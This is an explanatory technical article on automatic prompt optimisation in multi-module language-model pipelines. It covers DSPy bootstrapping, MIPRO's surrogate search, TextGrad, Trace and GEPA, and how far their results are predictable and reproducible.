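# Automatic prompt optimisation in multi-call language-model pipelines and its effect on predictability

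## Pipelines of model calls and prompts as parameters

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and returns more text. Many applications call a model several times during one task, using the output of one call as part of the prompt for the next. Such a program is a *pipeline* (also called an "LM program" or "compound AI system"), and each step that calls a model with its own prompt is a *module*. In automatic prompt optimisation, an algorithm called the *optimiser* writes or selects the prompts. A developer supplies the pipeline, some examples of the task and a way of scoring results. The optimiser tries different prompts and keeps those that give the whole pipeline the best score.

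This saves much manual work and can raise scores. It also means that no person wrote the text that steers the finished system, so *predictability* becomes a practical concern. Predictability here means how well anyone can forecast what an optimisation run will produce and how the resulting pipeline will behave.

### A pipeline with two modules

*Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (Khattab, Santhanam and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "How many storeys are in the castle David Gregory inherited?" When asked directly, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, named a castle that does not exist. Adding a search engine did not help when the program searched for the question as written, because no single passage answered it. A program that split the work into steps succeeded. The model first wrote a narrower query asking which castle Gregory had inherited, and the search returned a passage about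 Kinnairdy Castle. A second search found the number of storeys, and a final model call wrote the answer from the retrieved passages.

At its simplest, that program has two modules. Module 1 turns a question into a search query. A search tool, which has no prompt to tune, then fetches passages. Module 2 reads the question and the passages and writes the answer. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) call this kind of program a canonical test for optimisers. They run it on HotPotQA, a set of factual questions that each require two Wikipedia articles. Their version calls module 1 twice, so it makes three model calls with two prompts.

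An optimiser can change two parts of each prompt, the instruction and the demonstrations, while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The *instruction* describes the task in words. For module 1, it can be as short as a request for a simple search query that helps answer a complex question. A *demonstration* is a worked input-output example. For module 1, it pairs a question with a good query, and for module 2, it pairs a question and some passages with the right answer.

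The *metric* is the function that scores the pipeline's final output. For a question such as "When was the discoverer of Palomar 4 born?" it can check whether the output matches the known answer, 1889. A stricter metric could also require that the answer appear in one of the retrieved passages, so that a correct guess from the model's memory gets no credit. When no rule or known answer is enough, developers use a *judge*, a second language model that grades the output. All of these methods score only the final output, and the dataset doesn't include the query that module 1 should have written.

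A *rollout* is one run of the pipeline on one example, together with its score. The *trace* is the record of every module's input and output during the run. If the pipeline answers 1920, the score is zero, but only the trace shows whether module 1 wrote a query about the wrong astronomer or module 2 misread a good passage.

Researchers also measure an optimiser's budget in rollouts, though they count them slightly differently. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts each run of the pipeline, together with its evaluation, as one rollout. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) adds one for each call to the model that writes new prompts, which gives a budget of (validation examples + 1) × iterations. The difference is only one part in 51 with 50 validation examples, but it starts to matter for comparisons when validation sets are very small.

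Researchers divide the examples into three sets. The optimiser learns from the training set and may copy material from it into the prompts. The *validation set* is for choosing between *candidates*, each of which is a complete set of prompts for all modules. The *held-out test set* is kept out of the optimisation and used only to measure the result. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used 500 examples for training, 500 for development and up to 2,000 for the test. Many runs use far fewer examples. Chen selected prompts for multi-call systems on 15 to 50 validation examples, and with 50 examples each question accounts for two percentage points of the score.

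### From prompt templates to DSPy

Developers first built pipelines from prompt templates, long fixed strings that they had arrived at by trial and error. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) report in *DSPy* that in late September 2023 the code of LangChain, a popular library of ready-made pipeline components, contained 50 strings of more than 1,000 characters. Its prompts for database queries, written separately for each of several database products, averaged 1,058 characters. The count was informal and came from researchers presenting an alternative, and length alone is weak evidence of quality. Their objection to the practice is still sound. A string tuned by hand for one model and one pipeline may do badly with another, and they liken the work to setting a classifier's weights by hand. The problem is worse in pipelines because a change to the wording of module 1's prompt changes the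 text that module 2 receives.

In DSPy, a Python framework, the developer declares the inputs and outputs of each step in a *signature* and leaves the wording of the prompt to software. The signature for module 1 can be `context, question -> search_query`, and for module 2 `context, question -> answer`. DSPy expands the field names into an instruction. A DSPy module combines a signature with a way of carrying it out. `Predict` asks for the output directly, while `ChainOfThought` inserts a field for step-by-step reasoning before the output. The developer connects the modules with ordinary Python code, which can include loops and conditions.

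Since the developer has not fixed the prompt text, the instructions and demonstrations become *parameters*, values for an algorithm to set, much as training sets the weights of a neural network. The choice of model is also a parameter. Current DSPy keeps this division. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes another part, the adapter, which formats the signature and inputs into the prompt string and parses the reply. Two pipelines with identical signatures can therefore send different strings to the model.

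The *compile* step takes the program, the training examples and a metric, and returns the same program with its parameters filled in. Khattab and colleagues describe three stages. The optimiser, which they called a "teleprompter", first generates candidate values for each module. It then searches among combinations of them by running the pipeline and scoring the output. An optional last stage changes the program itself, for instance by running several compiled copies in parallel and taking a majority vote.

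The 2023 version concentrated on demonstrations, which it obtained using a method the same group had introduced a year earlier. The optimiser runs the pipeline on training questions, keeps the traces whose final answers pass the metric, and reuses each module's recorded input and output as a demonstration for that module. A training example containing only the Palomar question and the answer "1889" can therefore yield a sample query for module 1 without anyone writing one. Developers need labels only for final answers, so they can redesign the pipeline and compile again without annotating anything new. The method assumes that traces with correct answers contain good intermediate steps, but a pipeline can reach the right answer from a poor query, which the method will then store as a demonstration.

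The two-module program, using GPT-3.5, matched the reference answer on 31.2% of HotPotQA test questions when its demonstrations were randomly chosen question-answer pairs, and on 39.6% after compiling. Khattab and colleagues report that compiling takes minutes to tens of minutes.

### What single-prompt optimisers leave unsolved

Algorithms that search for better prompts existed before DSPy, but they optimised one prompt at a time. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE uses a language model to generate instructions that could have produced a few given input-output pairs, scores each instruction on a random part of the training data, and keeps the top scorers. On 24 short language tasks, its instructions did as well as or better than human-written ones.

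*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which adds a memory of earlier instructions. OPRO gives the proposing model these instructions with their training accuracies, sorted from lowest to highest, and asks for new ones that should score higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OPRO found the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the test problems with that instruction, compared with 71.8% with the well-known "Let's think step by step."

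Both methods depend on scoring an instruction directly, by inserting it, running the model and comparing the output with a label. In the two-module pipeline, only the whole system can be scored this way. Nobody has recorded the correct search query for each question, so module 1's instruction can't be scored separately, and the final score also depends on module 2's prompt. If the final score falls after the query instruction is changed, the new queries may be worse, or they may be better but return longer passages that module 2's old prompt handles badly. Working out which module's prompt caused a good or bad final score is the problem of *credit assignment*. The APE paper's definition of prompt engineering excludes prompts that chain several model queries together.

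### The optimisation problem

Agrawal and colleagues give a formal statement that covers pipelines of any length. Let $\Phi$ be a pipeline with $n$ modules and $\Pi = \langle \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n \rangle$ its prompts, where each $\pi_i$ contains an instruction and possibly demonstrations. An example is a pair $(x, m)$: an input $x$ and whatever the metric needs to judge the output, such as the known answer. The metric $\mu$ returns a number between 0 and 1. With the model weights fixed, the task is to find

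$$\Pi^* = \arg\max_{\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),\,m)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\text{rollouts} \le B .$$

The goal is to find the set of prompts with the highest expected score on examples from the task distribution $\mathcal{T}$, using at most $B$ rollouts. In the running example, $\Pi$ is the pair $\langle \pi_1, \pi_2 \rangle$.

Nobody can compute that expectation, because it covers all the questions users might ask. What an optimiser can compute is an average over a finite set $D$ of examples,

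$$\hat{J}_D(\Pi) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,m)\in D} \mu(\Phi(x;\Pi),\,m),$$

and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues in fact state their version of the problem as maximising this average over the training set. The two formulas look alike but ask for different things. The prompts that do best on 50 particular questions need not be the ones that do best on the next thousand.

Even the second, simpler problem cannot be solved exactly in practice. A prompt can be any string, and the metric does not score intermediate steps. Commercial models accessed over the internet do not expose the gradients used in ordinary neural-network training, and both examples and model calls are usually limited.

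Even if each module's options are narrowed to 10 instructions and 10 sets of demonstrations, there are 100 possible prompts per module and 100 × 100 = 10,000 candidates for the two-module pipeline. A four-module pipeline would have 100 million. Scoring all 10,000 candidates on 50 validation questions would take 500,000 rollouts. Chen's budget for HotPotQA was 1,020 rollouts, enough to score 20 candidates on 50 questions each.

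The modules share a score, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues point out that a change to one stage may make no difference until another stage has improved. Testing the 100 prompts for each module while holding the other module fixed would take only 200 evaluations, but it could therefore miss the best combination. Optimisers instead sample the space of combinations and use some rule to decide where to look next. MIPRO, introduced by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, fits a statistical model to the scores of combinations it has already tried, while GEPA and TextGrad have a language model revise prompts using written feedback.

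### Three questions of predictability

A search that covers only a small fraction of the space of possible prompts, guided by a small sample of examples, gives no guarantee about its result. A developer would like to know three things in advance, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested six optimisation methods on four tasks using Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised system scored below the plain zero-shot prompts. Yet on one task all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. The 49% figure is thus an average over tasks that behave differently, and features of the task may predict the result of a run better than the overall rate does. Developers may not notice a failed run because, according to *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), existing prompt compilers deploy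 the best-scoring candidate without a paired comparison against the uncompiled program.

A program's validation score can overstate how well it will do on new inputs. In the DSPy experiments on GSM8K, a compiled step-by-step program with GPT-3.5 solved 80.3% of the 300 problems used to select its demonstrations, but 72.9% of the official test problems. The *validation-test gap*, the chosen candidate's validation score minus its test score, was 7.4 points. Much of this gap probably came from a difference between the two sets of problems, because a version with randomly sampled demonstrations that included human-written reasoning fell nearly as far, from 78.6% to 72.4%. Selection may explain some of the rest, since the optimiser picked the demonstrations for their success on those 300 problems. The prompt with the best validation score may also not have the best test score. *The Optimizer Is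 the Agent* (2026) reports that a prompt that had skipped validation scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, while the best-validated prompt scored 49.3%. That is a difference of four examples, too few to show which prompt was better.

A score on a held-out test set predicts behaviour only for inputs like those in the set and for the model that produced the score. Yang and colleagues found that their optimised instructions also brought gains on other benchmarks in the same domain. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that a prompt's advantage on one benchmark often fails to transfer to another, and that changing the model does not remove the problem. The findings are compatible, because Yang and colleagues tested transfer between sets of mathematics problems, which are similar tasks. A stable score also does not imply stable behaviour. After a model upgrade,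 the two-module pipeline could still answer 60 questions in 100 correctly but fail on 15 that it used to get right, having gained 15 others.

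## Searching over instructions and examples

One family of optimisers writes all its prompt parts before it starts searching. For each module it prepares a list of possible instructions and a list of possible demonstration sets, and then it looks for a combination that scores well. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes the search space of MIPROv2, the current version of MIPRO, in this way:

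$$\mathcal{Z} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} (\mathcal{I}_j \times \mathcal{E}_j).$$

Here $n$ is the number of modules, $\mathcal{I}_j$ is the list of instructions for module $j$, and $\mathcal{E}_j$ is its list of demonstration sets. The optimiser scores as many members of $\mathcal{Z}$ as its budget allows and returns the best one. It can't return a prompt outside $\mathcal{Z}$, so the result depends as much on how the lists were built as on the search.

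### Bootstrapping demonstrations

The demonstrations come from *bootstrapping*, DSPy's method of reusing successful traces as examples. A *teacher* program produces the traces. It is the uncompiled pipeline itself unless the developer supplies another program. A trace counts as successful if its final output satisfies

$$\mu(\Phi(x), m) \ge \lambda$$

for a chosen threshold $\lambda$. The optimiser tries one training example after another until it has enough demonstrations.

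The threshold has to be chosen when the metric is graded, such as a judge's mark between 0 and 1, but not when it returns only right or wrong. NVIDIA's *Prompt Optimization Task*, the documentation for an evaluation tool that runs MIPROv2, lists the threshold as a required setting for graded metrics. A low threshold lets mediocre traces into the prompts, while a high one can leave the optimiser with too few demonstrations.

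A compiled pipeline can also act as the teacher for a second round of bootstrapping. Khattab and colleagues tried this with a one-step program that prompted GPT-3.5 to answer GSM8K problems without a separate reasoning step. It solved 24.0% of the development problems with no demonstrations, 44.0% after one round and 64.7% after two. Some demonstrations in the resulting prompts worked through the arithmetic inside the answer field. They passed the metric because it extracted only the final number, and they led the model to reason in the same way on new problems, although nobody had written that behaviour into the program.

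Faulty steps can enter a prompt in the same way. Khattab and colleagues print a compiled prompt for the query-writing module of their HotPotQA pipeline, and one of its demonstrations concerns a reference book about the Twilight novels. The question is when the first novel in the series came out. The recorded query, "When was the first of the vampire-themed fantasy romance novels published?", leaves out the name Twilight, although the passages already retrieved mention a second series that fits the same description. The trace still passed the metric, perhaps because the first search had already found a passage about Twilight, so the second hardly mattered.

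A weak query in a trace affects one answer, but if the trace becomes a demonstration, the query is included in every call the module makes. DSPy passes the trace to the metric along with the final output, so a developer who can describe a bad query in a rule can have the metric reject it. The developer then has to write a check on intermediate steps, which is part of the work bootstrapping otherwise saves.

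Some demonstration sets work much better than others, as Opsahl-Ong and colleagues saw in their optimisation runs. The simplest way to look for a good set is *random search*. The optimiser bootstraps many sets from the training examples in different random orders, scores each complete candidate on the validation set and keeps the best. Khattab and colleagues typically ran 10 to 20 trials on 150 to 300 validation examples, which comes to a few thousand runs of the pipeline. According to DSPy's guide to its optimisers, the candidates include the uncompiled program, so the winner can't score lower on validation than the program the developer started with. Random search needs no credit assignment because it compares whole candidates, but it doesn't use earlier scores to choose which set to try next.

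### How MIPRO writes its instructions

MIPRO (Multi-prompt Instruction Proposal Optimizer) searches over instructions as well as demonstrations, and uses a more efficient search method. It first bootstraps its demonstration sets. A language model called the *proposer* then writes a list of instructions for each module, using background material that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call *grounding*.

Part of this material is a summary of the training data. To produce it, a model reads the data in batches and notes patterns until it has replied five times that it has nothing to add. Another call then condenses the notes to two or three sentences. For HotPotQA, the summary described trivia-style questions on topics such as music, film and history. A separate model call reads the pipeline's source code and describes what the program seems to do. The proposer receives both summaries, some bootstrapped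 demonstrations for the module and a tip about style. The tip might be to be creative, keep the instruction concise, give the model a persona or invent a high-stakes scenario. According to DSPy's documentation for MIPROv2, the optimiser picks the tip at random so that it proposes different kinds of instruction.

Grounding helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested it with a different optimiser that changed only instructions. On HoVer, a four-module pipeline must find the Wikipedia evidence for a claim. The test score there was 25.3 with the original prompts, 25.7 after optimisation without grounding, and 32.5 with grounding. On ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles with nested negations, grounding lowered the score from 76.1 to 73.5.

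The proposer can also copy too much from its examples. The HotPotQA Conditional task has formatting rules that depend on the type of answer: lower case for people, no punctuation for places, "Peace!" at the end of dates and capitals for everything else. The starting instruction included all four. In one run, the winning instruction instead required lower case when giving the estimated GDP of the country where the first woman to win the physics Nobel was born, and capitals otherwise. It omitted the rules for places and dates, yet the training score rose from 13.8 to 26.6. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that instructions like this may work as disguised demonstrations, or that better credit assignment would have removed them.

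### Three approaches to credit assignment

Once it has a set of candidate instructions and examples, the optimiser has to work out which ones contributed to a good final score. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compare greedy, history-based and surrogate methods for doing this.

A *greedy* method changes one module at a time. It tries several new instructions for the query module while holding the answer module fixed, keeps the best, and then does the same for the answer module. Because only one prompt has changed, any change in the score comes from that prompt or from sampling noise. DSPy's COPRO works this way, with a documented default breadth of 10 and depth of 3, where depth is the number of rounds of improvement. Each additional module requires more computation, and the method can miss improvements that need changes in two modules at once. In preliminary experiments, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues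 found greedy search no more effective than the alternatives and considerably slower.

*History-based* methods extend OPRO to pipelines and rely on the proposer to judge past instructions from their scores. In the module-level version, the proposer writes each module's next instruction after reading a record of that module's past instructions, each listed with the whole pipeline's score. This assumes that the pipeline's score reflects the quality of every module's instruction. If a bad answer instruction ruins the output, a good query instruction tried at the same time gets the same low score. In a program-level version, the proposer sees complete sets of prompts and has to work out which prompts caused a low score, but this brought no apparent gain.

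MIPRO chooses which combination to try next using a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that predicts a candidate's score from the parts it contains. The proposer therefore only has to write instructions. But it writes them all before any candidate is scored, so after a failure MIPRO can only choose a different instruction from its list, whereas a history-based method can write a better one.

The evidence doesn't show that the surrogate is better when the search covers only instructions. Module-level OPRO scored 39.0 on the HotPotQA test and MIPRO's instruction-only version scored 36.8. Their respective scores were 73.5 and 71.5 on ScoNe, and 32.5 and 33.1 on HoVer. The main argument for the surrogate is that it can search over instructions and demonstrations together.

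### A few trials of MIPRO

MIPRO's surrogate is a *Tree-structured Parzen Estimator* (TPE). It sorts the past trials by score into a good group and the rest. From the good group it estimates $l(x)$, how probable the combination $x$ is among good trials, and from the rest it estimates $g(x)$. It then samples some combinations and tries the one with the highest ratio

$$\frac{l(x)}{g(x)}.$$

DSPy uses the TPE implementation in Optuna, an optimisation library. A developer's blog post, *dspy optuna prompt optimization* (2026), points out that MIPROv2 switches on the multivariate version, which models the choices jointly. The search can therefore account for a query instruction that works well only with certain demonstrations in the answer module.

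To save calls, MIPRO scores each combination on a *minibatch*, a small random sample of examples (35 by default in MIPROv2). Every five steps, it takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full validation set. At the end, it returns the combination with the best score on the full set.

This example uses the two-module pipeline with three query instructions (Q1 to Q3) and three demonstration sets for the answer module (D1 to D3). Everything else is fixed, and all the numbers are invented.

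| Trial | Query instruction | Answer demonstrations | Correct out of 35 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 | D1 | 13 | 37% |
| 2 | Q2 | D2 | 13 | 37% |
| 3 | Q3 | D1 | 17 | 49% |
| 4 | Q1 | D2 | 11 | 31% |
| 5 | Q2 | D3 | 15 | 43% |

Suppose the surrogate classes the best two trials, 3 and 5, as good. Q3 appears in one of these two trials and in none of the other three. Adding one to every count, so that no option has probability zero, gives $l = 2/5$ and $g = 1/6$, a ratio of 2.4. The same calculation gives 1.2 for Q2 and 0.4 for Q1. The ratios for the demonstration sets are 2.4 for D3, 1.2 for D1 and 0.4 for D2. A simplified surrogate that multiplies the two ratios would score Q3 with D3 at 5.76, the highest of the nine pairs, although no trial has used that pair. It would score Q2 with D2 at 0.48.

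Suppose that over thousands of questions, Q2 with D2 would be right 46% of the time, more often than any other pair, and Q3 with D1 only 40%. The surrogate has then moved away from the best pair because of one unlucky minibatch. This is quite likely, because at an accuracy of 40%, a score on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, larger than the 6-point difference between the pairs. If each pair gets its own minibatch, the better one will fail to score higher about one time in three.

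The full evaluation catches some of these errors. After trial 5, Q3 with D1 has the best average, so the optimiser runs it on, say, 500 validation questions, where it scores 40%, well below the 49% on its minibatch. This prevents a lucky score from deciding the final choice, but it doesn't help Q2 with D2, which never reached a full evaluation. That pair first needs another minibatch, which it may get because TPE samples at random.

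For HotPotQA, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave each of the two modules 30 instructions and 30 demonstration sets, which makes 900 possible prompts per module and 810,000 combinations for the pipeline. MIPRO was limited to about 300 minibatch trials, so it never tried most of these combinations. But each instruction and each demonstration set appeared in about ten trials on average, alongside different partners. This repetition lets a surrogate model average out some of the noise in a single minibatch.

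### What the original experiments found

In 2024, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks, four with multi-stage pipelines and three with a single module. The pipelines ran on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions. The table gives average test scores over five runs.

| Task | Original prompts | Best instruction-only method | Best demonstration-only method | MIPRO |
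|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA Conditional | 6 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| ScoNe | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| Iris (flower species) | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, misspelled prompt | 32 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart Disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

The main claim was that MIPRO outperformed the baselines on five of the seven tasks, by as much as 13 points. Four of those wins are clear, but the fifth, on HotPotQA, is a statistical tie because MIPRO led demonstrations alone by only 0.2 points. The 13-point lead was also over demonstrations alone, on HotPotQA Conditional, where MIPRO led the best instruction-only method by about 9 points.

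Demonstrations mattered more than instructions on most of the tasks. Good demonstrations raised the Iris program's score from 40.9 to 94.1, while new instructions alone lowered it. MIPRO did worse than demonstrations alone on Iris and Heart Disease, although the gap on Iris is only about four of the 75 flowers in the test set. On ScoNe and HoVer, the gains from demonstrations came partly from GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model that produced the traces for bootstrapping.

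The exception was HotPotQA Conditional, where new instructions alone did better than demonstrations alone, and combining the two did much better than either. Each of the task's formatting rules applies to only some answers, so a few examples may not cover every rule. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues conclude that instructions matter most when a task has conditional rules that the model wouldn't infer by itself and a few examples can't convey. The optimiser needed a starting instruction that stated the rules, because it couldn't derive them from the data. This would also explain why rewriting the starting instruction for Heart Disease achieved nothing, since that instruction gave no criteria for a diagnosis.

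These results concern models that are now several generations old. A current model may already do much of what the demonstrations taught Llama-3-8B.

### MIPROv2 today

MIPROv2 is still a standard baseline. Both *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) run it alongside GEPA, which rewrites prompts from written feedback. DSPy has shifted its emphasis towards GEPA, and its *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* now uses the method to introduce newcomers to prompt optimisation.

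Direct comparisons of GEPA and MIPROv2 give mixed results. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) cites a reported lead of more than 10% for GEPA over MIPROv2, and *SecureForge* (2026) found GEPA significantly better than MIPRO at reducing vulnerabilities in generated code. *PrefPO* (2026) introduces a competing optimiser and compares it with both. MIPROv2 led on three of the nine tasks and GEPA on two. The new optimiser averaged 0.875, MIPROv2 0.873 and GEPA 0.870. These averages are too close to rank the three, because MIPROv2's scores on single tasks had error margins of up to 0.038.

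MIPROv2 can also fail to improve a good program. In *MAGE* (2026), a program that reasoned step by step scored 71.1% before optimisation and 68.9% after, with error margins of 8.3 and 11.3 points respectively. The drop may be noise, but the program showed no gain. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) applied MIPRO to multi-agent systems and guarded against such results by keeping the new prompts only when they beat the originals on validation data.

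DSPy's guide recommends MIPROv2 for developers who can run 40 or more trials and have at least 200 examples, a minimum meant to limit overfitting to the data used for selection. The guide says a typical simple optimisation run costs about two dollars and takes about ten minutes. The cost of a large run is harder to forecast. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* notes that MIPROv2's "heavy" setting has no cap on metric calls, so the paper could report only the number used in its experiments.

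### Where randomness enters

Two runs of MIPROv2 on the same program and data can return different prompts because every stage involves randomness. Setting a random seed controls only some of it.

| Stage | What varies | Does the seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Which training examples the teacher tries, and in what order | Yes |
| Bootstrapping | The model's replies, and so which traces pass the metric | No |
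| Proposing instructions | The tip given to the proposer | Yes |
| Proposing instructions | The wording of each instruction, written at a default temperature of 1.0 | No |
| Search | Which examples fall into each minibatch | Yes |
| Search | Which combinations TPE tries | Only if the earlier scores are identical |
| Scoring | The model's replies to the same prompts | No |

*Temperature* controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran the pipelines at a temperature of 0.7 in most experiments, so evaluating the same candidate twice on the same questions could give different scores.

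Early differences affect the rest of the run. If the teacher happens to answer one more training question correctly, a new trace enters the demonstration lists. The proposer may then receive a different example and write different instructions, and the search starts with a different set of candidates.

DSPy's default seed for MIPROv2 is 9, so two runs with default settings repeat many of the same random choices. A developer who reruns the optimiser to see how much its results vary needs to change the seed each time, or they will underestimate the variation.

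## Rewriting prompts from written feedback

When a query instruction fails, MIPRO can only try another one from its list. A developer tuning the pipeline by hand would read the failed run, notice that the query named the wrong astronomer, and reword the instruction to prevent that mistake. Several optimisers automate this process by giving a language model a description of what happened in a run and why the result was poor, then having it write a better prompt.

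*Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* describes ProTeGi, an early version of the idea that worked on single prompts. ProTeGi runs a prompt on a small batch of examples and has a model describe the prompt's flaws. If a sentiment prompt labels the post "Oh great, another Monday!" as neutral, the model might mention sarcasm in its description, and the next version of the prompt can warn about it. Researchers call these descriptions "textual gradients". In a pipeline, the description also has to reach the module that caused the failure.

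### Passing criticism backwards with TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, extended textual gradients to whole pipelines. It treats a pipeline as a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, with an edge from each text to any text produced from it. After a run, it works backwards from the evaluation of the final output, asking a model to criticise each node in turn.

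Suppose the two-module pipeline answers the Palomar question with 1920 instead of 1889. An evaluator writes what is wrong with the answer. A model then reads this criticism and the answer module's input and reply, and explains how the module's prompt and the passages should have differed. TextGrad uses the criticism of the passages to obtain criticism of the search query, and uses that to obtain criticism of module 1's prompt. This last criticism might be advice to name the astronomer in the query. Another model call then rewrites each prompt using its criticism.

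The general rule is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \bigcup_{w \in \text{Successors}(v)} \nabla_f\!\left(v,\, w,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right).$$

Here $v$ is a text such as the query, $w$ is a text that the pipeline produced from it, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the evaluation. For a step that calls a model, $\nabla_f$ is another model call. It takes $v$, $w$ and the criticism of $w$, and returns criticism of $v$. If several later steps used $v$, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them. A graph with $n$ edges needs up to $n$ extra model calls per iteration to produce the criticism.

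Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested TextGrad's prompt optimisation by having GPT-3.5 answer questions and the stronger GPT-4o criticise the answers. Each of the 12 iterations used three training examples. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task, from 76.7% to 79.8% on word sorting and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. DSPy's random search over demonstrations reached 84.9% on counting and matched TextGrad on the other two tasks. Adding DSPy's demonstrations to TextGrad's instruction raised GSM8K accuracy to 82.1%, so the two kinds of change were partly complementary. The results support rewriting prompts from criticism, but each task used only one prompt, so they don't show whether criticism can be used to identify which module in a pipeline needs changing.

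### Why "gradient" is an analogy

Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves call the gradient a metaphor. In calculus, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \sum_{w} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial v},$$

where every term is a number. The sum measures how much a tiny change in $v$ would change the loss $\mathcal{L}$. If the loss is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction will reduce the loss.

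TextGrad computes no derivatives. The derivative symbols in its equations stand for paragraphs of advice, and the union symbol means placing those paragraphs side by side. It also has no equivalent of a small step, since the model that rewrites a prompt may change one word or all of them. The advice can be wrong, so a new prompt may well score lower than the old one. In its prompt experiments, TextGrad therefore ran each new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if the score improved. This check stops the validation score from falling, but it would do so even if the prompts were rewritten at random.

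*How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) identifies a more specific weakness in TextGrad. As the paper formally describes it, TextGrad criticises each input to a step without considering the step's other inputs. This is a problem for the answer module, which receives a question and some passages, because nobody can tell whether a passage was useful without reading the question. The paper's more general method lets the criticism of each input depend on the others.

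### Showing the whole run to one model with Trace

In *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024) replaced the chain of criticisms with a single model call. Their framework, Trace, records how each value in a run led to the next and extracts the part of the record that connects the adjustable parameters to the output. Its optimiser, OptoPrime, writes this part in the style of a short program, adds the feedback on the final output, and prompts a model to suggest new parameter values.

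The report illustrates the format with arithmetic. It lists the steps `a = bar(x)`, `y = add(b, a)` and `z = mul(a, y)`, with the values $x=-1$, $b=1$, $a=2$, $y=3$ and $z=6$. It describes `bar` only as "negative scaling", and the feedback is that the output should be larger. A model couldn't tell which way to move $x$ from the output alone, but it can work out from the steps that lowering $x$ raises $a$ and therefore $z$. If `bar` multiplies by −2, changing $x$ to −2 raises the output from 6 to 20.

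In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, OptoPrime performed worse without this record. On random numerical problems, it matched Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, when given the steps, but struggled when it had only the feedback. Its performance also dropped sharply without the steps in a task where it wrote control code for a simulated robot arm.

OptoPrime can change code as well as prompts. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, it raised the score of a step-by-step DSPy program from 70.4% to 78.6%, while DSPy's COPRO reached 71.6%. The comparison is uneven because OptoPrime could also rewrite the functions that built the prompt and extracted the answer. The metric required answers in the right format, so better extraction code could account for part of the lead.

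Cheng and colleagues also reran TextGrad's experiments. The two optimisers had similar success rates, but OptoPrime took about 56 minutes on object counting and TextGrad about 143. Even with the released code, they couldn't reproduce TextGrad's published numbers exactly, and got 72.0% on word sorting instead of 79.8%. They used a different version of GPT-3.5, which may explain some of the difference. OptoPrime isn't guaranteed to find the best parameters. One call also has to take in the whole record, so the model's context limit and debugging ability restrict the size of pipeline OptoPrime can handle.

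### GEPA step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written feedback with an evolutionary search. It keeps a pool of candidates and produces new ones by revising the prompts of old ones. Besides the metric, the developer supplies a *feedback function*, which returns a score and an explanation in words. For generated code, the explanation can include compiler errors. For HotPotQA, Agrawal and colleagues used a feedback function that listed the relevant documents the pipeline still hadn't found at each stage.

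The algorithm runs as follows.

1. GEPA splits the available examples into a feedback set, which supplies material for rewriting, and a validation set, which it uses only for scores.
2. It puts the original pipeline in the pool and scores it on every validation example.
3. It chooses a parent from the pool, using the Pareto rule explained below.
4. It chooses one module of that parent. The modules take turns.
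5. It runs the parent on a minibatch from the feedback set, three examples in the published experiments, and collects the traces, scores and written feedback.
6. It gives a model the module's current prompt and this material. The model diagnoses the successes and failures and writes a new prompt for the module. This is the *reflection* step.
7. It runs the pipeline with the new prompt on the same minibatch. If the average score hasn't risen, GEPA discards the new candidate.
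8. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the candidate to the pool and scores it on every validation example.
9. It repeats steps 3 to 8 until it has used up the rollout budget, then returns the candidate with the best average validation score.

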